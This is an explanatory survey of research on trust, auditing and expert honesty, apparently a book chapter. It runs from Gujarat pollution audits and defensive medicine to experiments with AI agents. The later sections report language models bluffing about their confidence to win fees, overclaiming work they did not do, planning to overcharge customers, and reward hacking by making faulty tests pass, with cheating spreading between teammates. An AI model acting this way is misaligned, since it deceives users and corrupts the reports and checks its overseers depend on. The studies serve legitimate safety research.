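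A customer or regulator who cannot judge an expert can rely on a professional checker, but the checker's honesty is uncertain too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling requires highly polluting plants to submit yearly emissions reports by private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although measuring emissions properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably took no measurements. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, but a reputation for leniency attracted clients.

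In ordinary audits, 29 percent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues write in a research summary that auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit when 59 percent actually were. The audits therefore reported at most one violation in eight. By comparison, trust in the earlier example of Alice and Bobble required checks that caught at least five cheats in six.

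The researchers and the regulator tested a reform for two years on a random half of 473 plants. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

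Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the reform applied. Most of the dishonesty therefore came from self-interested auditors responding to who chose, paid and checked them, not from a fixed group of dishonest firms.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The cuts were largest at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

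Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus was probably not enough on its own. The highest fee was 17,500 rupees more than the lowest, but travelling to a plant and analysing its samples added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor who cared only about that year's fee would still have skipped the work, so the fear of losing future assignments or his licence probably mattered too.

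The engineers who repeated the measurements had less to gain from a false result than the auditors did. Their colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they had no reason to seek a reputation for leniency. The engineers could still have been careless or corrupt, but the reform did not depend on their being unusually honest.

### Taxpayers who expect an audit

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied whether Danes pay their taxes because they are honest or because they cannot get away with cheating. In an experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

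For about 95 percent of income in Denmark, a third party such as an employer or bank also reports the amount to the tax authority. A working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3 percent for this income and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports, or roughly 2 percent overall. The low overall rate is weak evidence that Danes are honest, because most of their income gives them little chance to cheat. Honesty probably plays some part, since people declared most of their self-reported income even though it was easier to hide. The 37 percent figure may be too low, because auditors cannot find every undeclared payment.

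In the 2010 working paper, Kleven and colleagues found that the threat letters increased self-reported income, and increased it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. People audited the year before also declared substantially more, which Kleven and colleagues attribute to a higher estimate of the risk of detection. Threats could recover almost nothing from income that employers and banks report, because evasion there was already close to zero.

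Gujarat's auditors were also third parties, but the plants they reported on paid them. A bank has little to gain from hiding a customer's interest payments, so its reports can replace much of the auditing that would otherwise be needed.

### Doctors who fear blame

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to avoid a lawsuit or blame. It is the closest field counterpart of the defensive player, who puts extra weight d on a bad outcome. Suppose a test costs 300, and finding a disease is worth 20,000 to the patient. A doctor who weighs only these amounts orders the test when the chance of disease is above 1.5 percent. If missing the disease would also cost the doctor 40,000 in legal trouble and lost reputation, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. Patients whose risk is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent then get a test that costs more than it is worth to them.

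Researchers can infer how fear of lawsuits affects doctors by comparing care under different liability rules. Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) found that, among elderly Americans with heart disease, medical spending fell by 5 to 9 percent in states that directly limited doctors' liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) used a rule that bars active-duty soldiers, but not their families, from suing over treatment in military hospitals. The paper estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent without measurable harm to patients. Both results are consistent with fear of lawsuits leading doctors to provide care of little value.

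Research on childbirth points the other way. Currie and MacLeod, in *First Do No Harm?* (2008), found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more caesarean sections and more complications. Another reform, which stopped patients from collecting a whole award from one wealthy defendant, reduced both. A caesarean can itself cause harm and lead to a lawsuit, so lower liability can make doctors more willing to perform one. Making each defendant pay only for their own share of the blame can give doctors more reason to be careful.

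Estimates therefore differ partly because the laws and treatments differ. A cap limits the award but still allows the lawsuit, while immunity prevents both. Malpractice insurance pays most awards, so much of a doctor's d consists of time, worry and damage to reputation, which a cap may hardly change.

The effect of liability also depends on the mix of doctors, since it can push a fearful doctor to order needless tests and stop a self-interested one from performing needless operations. Hall and colleagues cite an experiment by Fangwen Lu in which doctors acting out of self-interest prescribed unnecessary or overpriced drugs to insured patients. A medical record of an unneeded prescription or test does not show whether the doctor ordered it for self-protection, for money or by mistake.

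### Skill, selection and wider responses

Field researchers measure honesty best when a repair takes little skill. Nearly every shop could fix the loose memory modules, so high prices had little to do with incompetence. In an earlier German experiment with a harder fault, only 75 percent of repairs succeeded, and Kerschbamer and colleagues say that its design could not cleanly separate fraud from incompetence. The boiler engineer's work is more like the harder fault. In a new project described in *Electronics Repair Study* (Kerschbamer 2026), 360 shops in 12 European countries are each due to carry out one repair for a customer who names the fault and one for a customer who does not. Comparing the two repairs within each shop removes differences between shops. The study will exclude shops that cannot complete both repairs, so its results will describe the honesty of competent shops.

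The businesses in these studies may also be unusual. Rasch and Waibel had to leave out garages that do not publish accounts, and the Berlin sample contained only shops with several reviews. Every business had to be in business when the researchers arrived, so the samples would miss Ely and Välimäki's honest mechanic, whom nobody hires because honest repairs look suspicious. In Gujarat, the auditors who worked under the reform had volunteered for it, and about 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year.

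Experiments with undercover customers also measure the effect of changing one person's behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. In Antalya, naming the fault saved a customer 44 lira. The shops' receipts averaged about 122 lira per repair across all the researchers' visits. If the shops need that much to cover rent and wages, and every customer learned to name the fault, the price for informed customers would have to rise towards 122 lira or some shops would close. Customers would then save much less than 44 lira each on average.

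The Gujarat audit reform comes closer to showing how a whole system responds, because auditors changed their reports and plants then changed their emissions. But the reform covered only half of the plants, and auditors could still sell ordinary audits to the others. A statewide reform would have eliminated that market. Auditors would then have had more to lose from a ban, but plants would have had more reason to look for ways to bribe them.

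## AI agents as players of unknown honesty and ability

When German garages missed faults or billed for work they had not done, Rasch and Waibel could not tell whether the cause was dishonesty or carelessness. Researchers who use AI agents as players can often separate the two. The agents in these studies are language models, programs that produce text and can make moves in a game or run code. A researcher can tell a model exactly how likely it is to succeed at a task, so a false report is hard to explain as an honest mistake. She can also write the payoffs and a partner's record into the instructions, clear the model's memory between games, and repeat a run thousands of times at little cost. The agents' conduct also matters in its own right, because people now delegate real work to them.

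### Reporting confidence to win work

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which always works, or pay an AI agent a fee smaller than the effort she would save. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. An honest agent always reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often a task is easy for them. The user doesn't know the agent's honesty or ability, and she sees its result only if she delegates.

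In most earlier reputation models, clients doubted either an expert's motives or her skill. Here the user doubts both, and one report can reduce one doubt while increasing the other. If strategic agents overstate their confidence, an agent that admits low confidence looks more honest but less able.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, her own effort costs 6 and the fee is 2. The agent succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. Doing the task herself brings her 4, and delegating brings 10p − 2, where p is the chance of success, so she should delegate when p is above 0.6. Suppose also that strategic agents always report high confidence. A high report then comes either from an agent with an easy task or from a strategic agent with a hard one. Let θ be expected ability, the average share of tasks that are easy, and h the chance that the agent is honest. If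 honesty and ability are independent, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task are

θ / ((1 − h)(1 − θ))

Arghal and colleagues call these odds the trust index. A high report is worth acting on if the index is at least (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.6), or 4/3. When θ is 0.5, the index is 1/(1 − h), so at least a quarter of agents must be honest to meet this threshold. When θ is 0.6, the index is 1.5 even with no honest agents, so the user should delegate every time.

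A user may therefore delegate to strategic agents if they are able enough, but she loses most of the benefit that honest agents would bring. At θ = 0.6, she earns 4.2 per task when all agents are strategic, barely more than the 4 she would earn alone. If all agents were honest, she would delegate only the easy tasks and earn 5.8.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, except where reports make no difference to payoffs. If the user expected every agent to tell the truth, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail one time in ten. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing. The claim would even make the agent look more able, because able agents draw easy tasks more often.

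In the last round, strategic agents always bluff if a high report gets them hired. In the round before, a failed bluff can damage their reputation. Suppose able agents find 80 percent of tasks easy, the others find 20 percent easy, and both kinds are equally common. With the payoffs above, and if strategic agents always bluff, the user stops trusting an agent that fails once after a high report, unless she was at least 87 percent sure beforehand that it was honest. If she was that sure, a strategic agent bluffs every time, however patient it is.

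If she was less sure, a bluff on a hard task earns the fee now and loses the next one with probability 0.8, so strategic agents always bluff if the present fee counts for more than 0.8 of the next one. More patient agents bluff only part of the time. When half of agents are honest, they bluff on 45 percent of hard tasks in equilibrium. The rate cannot be lower because a low report makes an agent look less able. Unless strategic agents bluff often enough to make a low report good evidence of honesty, an agent that admits doubt will not be hired next time. Making the agents still more patient does not reduce the rate but changes how often the user gives them another chance, much as Alice's checking rate depended only on Bobble's payoffs.

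An agent can also have a reason to report too little confidence, because a user who does not hire it never sees it fail. But reporting an easy task as hard is worthwhile only if a low report makes the user at least as willing to hire the agent as a high one does, which reverses the reports' usual meaning. Honest agents report every easy task as easy, so strategic agents can reverse that meaning only if they outnumber the honest ones. Under-reporting in equilibrium therefore requires h to be below one half, whatever the fee or the value of the task. In such an equilibrium, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones.

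### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues gave the first round of this game to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They told it to play a strategic, able agent and maximise its fees over the two rounds. They also gave it its true chance of success (85 or 15 percent) and the user's current beliefs about it. They collected about 4,000 reports across 25 combinations of beliefs and four weights on the present round. The user was simulated by a calculation that followed Bayes' rule.

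The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks when the user's beliefs made her willing to delegate.

| Weight on the present round | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust would survive a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust would survive a failure: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
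| Trust would not survive a failure: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Trust would not survive a failure: equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The close agreement between the averages in the last two rows at the lower weights is partly a coincidence. The equilibrium rates that average 57 percent range from 14 to 93 percent depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52 and 62 percent. The model bluffed more when the present round mattered more, as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation, but it also did so when its reputation was safe and it should always have bluffed.

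The researchers also asked the model to state the payoff it expected from each report. When the stated totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95 percent of the time. But the totals were wrong. They implied a 68 percent chance that the user would act on a high report, when she was certain to, and they included less than half of the next fee, which was guaranteed. So the model seems to have optimised reasonably well against a user more suspicious than the real one. This diagnosis depends on how the researchers asked. When the instructions requested a direct forecast of the user's behaviour, most of the payoff the model gave up came from failing to act on its own forecast.

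The wording of the instructions also affected bluffing. With the same payoffs and beliefs, the bluffing rate on hard tasks ranged from 56 to 86 percent across five versions, and the headline figure of 56 percent is the lowest.

Even at that rate of exaggeration, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 percent of the gains from honest reports. Of that loss, 71 percent comes from information that the reports no longer carry, so even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would lose nearly half of the gains. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would do better without an agent unless at least 64 percent of them were able.

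In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. Its average stated confidence was 82 percent outside the game and 86 percent inside it, while its accuracy fell from 73 percent to about 67 percent. Answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more were right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent inside it. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell.

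Because the instructions cast the model as a strategic player, these results don't measure how often it would exaggerate otherwise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents' reports of their own work after they were asked to review a set of files. In 68 percent of runs, the agent did not open every file. Runs in which the agent overstated what it had done were 1.8 times as likely to miss a planted defect as runs that covered everything. As in the Confidence Game, the user could not have detected the problem from the final report alone and would have had to check the record of the agent's actions.

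### Models as advisers

In the Confidence Game the agent has only two possible reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the wider choice of reports that the biased sender has in Crawford and Sobel's model. Each language model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message to a receiver. The language model's payoff was highest if the receiver's action exceeded the number by a stated bias.

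Across nearly 40,000 messages, the models typically stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two different messages, so the models revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

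This is the rule m = x + b/α from the model with naive listeners, with α = 1, so it suits only a listener who takes every message literally. The receiver in this study learned to subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. People in Cai and Wang's experiment also revealed more than they should have, but the models' messages were far more uniform than people's usually are.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium contains. Four models that work through a problem before answering named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, and the other four almost never did. The formula is a textbook result, so the models may have recalled some of these answers instead of calculating them. Naming intervals lowered the models' payoffs in 29 of 32 comparisons. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned to interpret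 each model's messages, and a sender gains nothing by being vague to such a receiver. The study therefore does not show what these models would do with a receiver whose mistakes they could exploit.

### Models as sellers and customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) use GPT-5.1 to play both the experts and the customers in a repair market. Four experts set prices, and each of four customers either chooses an expert or stays out of the market and receives 1.6. A customer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 to her. A big repair costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while a small repair costs 2 and fixes only a small one. In the basic version, customers cannot see which repair they got.

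When the researchers gave the experts no objective, the experts always planned to do the small repair and charge for the big one. Their average prices were 5 and 8, so a customer would have lost 3 on average, and no customer hired them. Adding one sentence that told the experts to care only about fairness, or only about the joint payoff, removed most of the cheating. In the basic trust game, the term m determines whether a partner is trustworthy, and here the researchers set its equivalent by editing the instructions.

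When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers soon bought repairs, but the cheating continued. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had no consistent effect. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, recognition reduced customers' total income from 160 to 55, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying away. When experts had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' total income from 103 to 184.

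The customers' main weakness was that they looked at prices and not at what experts stood to gain. In another version, customers could see which repair they got and experts had to charge the matching price. Experts told to maximise their own payoff charged on average 5 for the small repair and 9 for the large one, so they made a profit of 3 on either and had no reason to choose the wrong one. Experts with no objective charged 4 and 7, which made the small repair more profitable whatever the customer needed. In theory, customers should have accepted prices of 5 and 9 and refused prices of 4 and 7, but they did the opposite. Refusing 5 and 9 was not necessarily a mistake, because many of those experts planned to cheat even though they gained nothing by it.

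Erlei and Meub compared these markets with earlier ones in which people played both roles. The models' markets had more customers and lower prices, and a few sellers took more of the business. Rules that helped human customers, such as making the repair visible, often did not help the models.

In experiments reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) found that human customers hired AI experts less often than human ones unless a liability rule protected the customers. When human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, many chose to maximise the joint payoff. If customers could see the chosen objectives, these experts won business from selfish ones, and the markets did better than markets with only people. The gains disappeared when customers could not see the objectives. Publishing a model's objective shows customers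 part of a player's type, which a human expert deciding alone can hardly do. This works only if customers have reason to believe that the model uses the published objective.

### Leaving out checks

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measures trust by the paid checks an agent skips, much as Perret and colleagues do in their simulations. Four agents have to assemble a four-part password, and each can solve only its own arithmetic puzzle for free. For the other puzzles, an agent sees which teammates support an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees all remaining agents, who keep their coins. A wrong password eliminates the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

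Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script, so Chen can decide when it is wrong. Some models check more than others regardless of what their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game on all teammates combined.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
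|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the top four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent, and the two smaller models cut theirs much less. After an early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as though it had no history with the partner, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it would have without the failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also directed a larger share of their checks at the teammate responsible, with GPT-5.1's share rising from 7 to 48 percent. The two Claude models spread their checks over the team as before.

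When the partner failed only after three reliable games, checking rose again, from 1.3 to 2.5 per game for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.2 to 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suspicion then eased as the partner played well, but more slowly than trust had formed. After failures in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 percent of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 24 percent after failures in games 1 and 5. A player who only counted failures would treat both records alike, and one who gave recent events more weight would be more suspicious in the second case. The timing of failures affected whom the model checked, but the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

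GPT-5.1 earned the most in every version of the game and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. Almost all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's eliminations came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Trust is not necessarily the better policy in general, because the game's penalty for hesitating is severe and the puzzles are easy. The samples are also small, and each model played only five runs with the reliable partner.

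Researchers have also given language models versions of Berg and colleagues' investment game, and the amounts the models send do not always follow the partner's record. *Social Priors* (2026) compares two groups of trained models, labeled prosocial and antisocial. After three exchanges in which a partner had exploited them, both groups sent none of their $10. After ten such exchanges, the prosocial models sent $4.30, although the evidence against the partner was stronger. After ten fair exchanges, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to a person described no further and $3.70 to one described as a user of AI assistants, while the prosocial models sent about $8.60 to either. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), attempts to build rapport with a DeepSeek model before the game reduced the amount it invested when the stakes were higher.

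### Copying a teammate's cheat

In Chen's game, an agent could judge from a teammate's record how far to rely on that teammate. A record can also change the agent's own behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway.

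Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, before the record contained anything, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up experiment traced much of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which defined code that passes the tests as accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

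The next table combines several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a working method and has reason to think the team tolerates cheating. The drop in cheating after an audit suggests that perceived tolerance matters. But a third of agents cheated even after a reviewer's rejection, so knowing the method probably matters too. In the inspection games, a check that missed an offence let one offender escape. Here, a faulty check also encourages every agent that sees its verdict, and catching the cheat does not undo the effect if the code stays in the record.

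Cheating carried over to new work mainly when the same agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record in that conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and the record had no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends on the task as well as the network.

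Honest agents could stop the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

The models differed greatly. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another experiment, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. Fourteen of the 17 experiments tested only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17, so the figures do not measure how often such episodes begin in ordinary use.

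### People, AI systems and the theory

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) recovers a model's prior about partners' trustworthiness from a long chain of linked answers in the investment game, then explores using the most human-like model as a stand-in for the public. According to the literature summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models can reproduce human patterns in trust and cooperation games, but the results are sensitive to wording and some models are more cooperative than people.

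Agreement with known human results is weaker support for using language models in place of people than it seems. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Cui and others of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Finding an effect in a language model is therefore poor evidence that people show it. The models may also have been trained on the original studies. Hullman and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose and improve experiments, or combining simulations with a human sample that can correct their errors.

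The experiments test theoretical assumptions that are hard to isolate with people, such as the standard models' assumption that each player has a fixed type. Vaid's agents had the same instructions and underlying program, yet they cheated rarely or nearly always depending on what their teammates had done. A player who estimates the share of honest partners from agents working alone would therefore misjudge the same agents in a team. The calculation of trust thresholds still holds, but the share of trustworthy partners depends on the setting.

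*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that a reputation rule built to restrain a perfectly calculating seller in an online market may not change how a language model behaves, since the model also responds to the wording of its instructions. In Erlei and Meub's markets, reputation helped customers in one version and hurt them in another, a pattern consistent with this.

The same sensitivity limits what a buyer can learn by testing an agent before relying on it. Kovařík and colleagues' checks work because Alice runs the same program she will later deal with. But a company that supplies a language model can add instructions that users never see, and in the Confidence Game the wording alone changed the bluffing rate by 30 percentage points. A test under one set of instructions may therefore not show how the model will behave under another.
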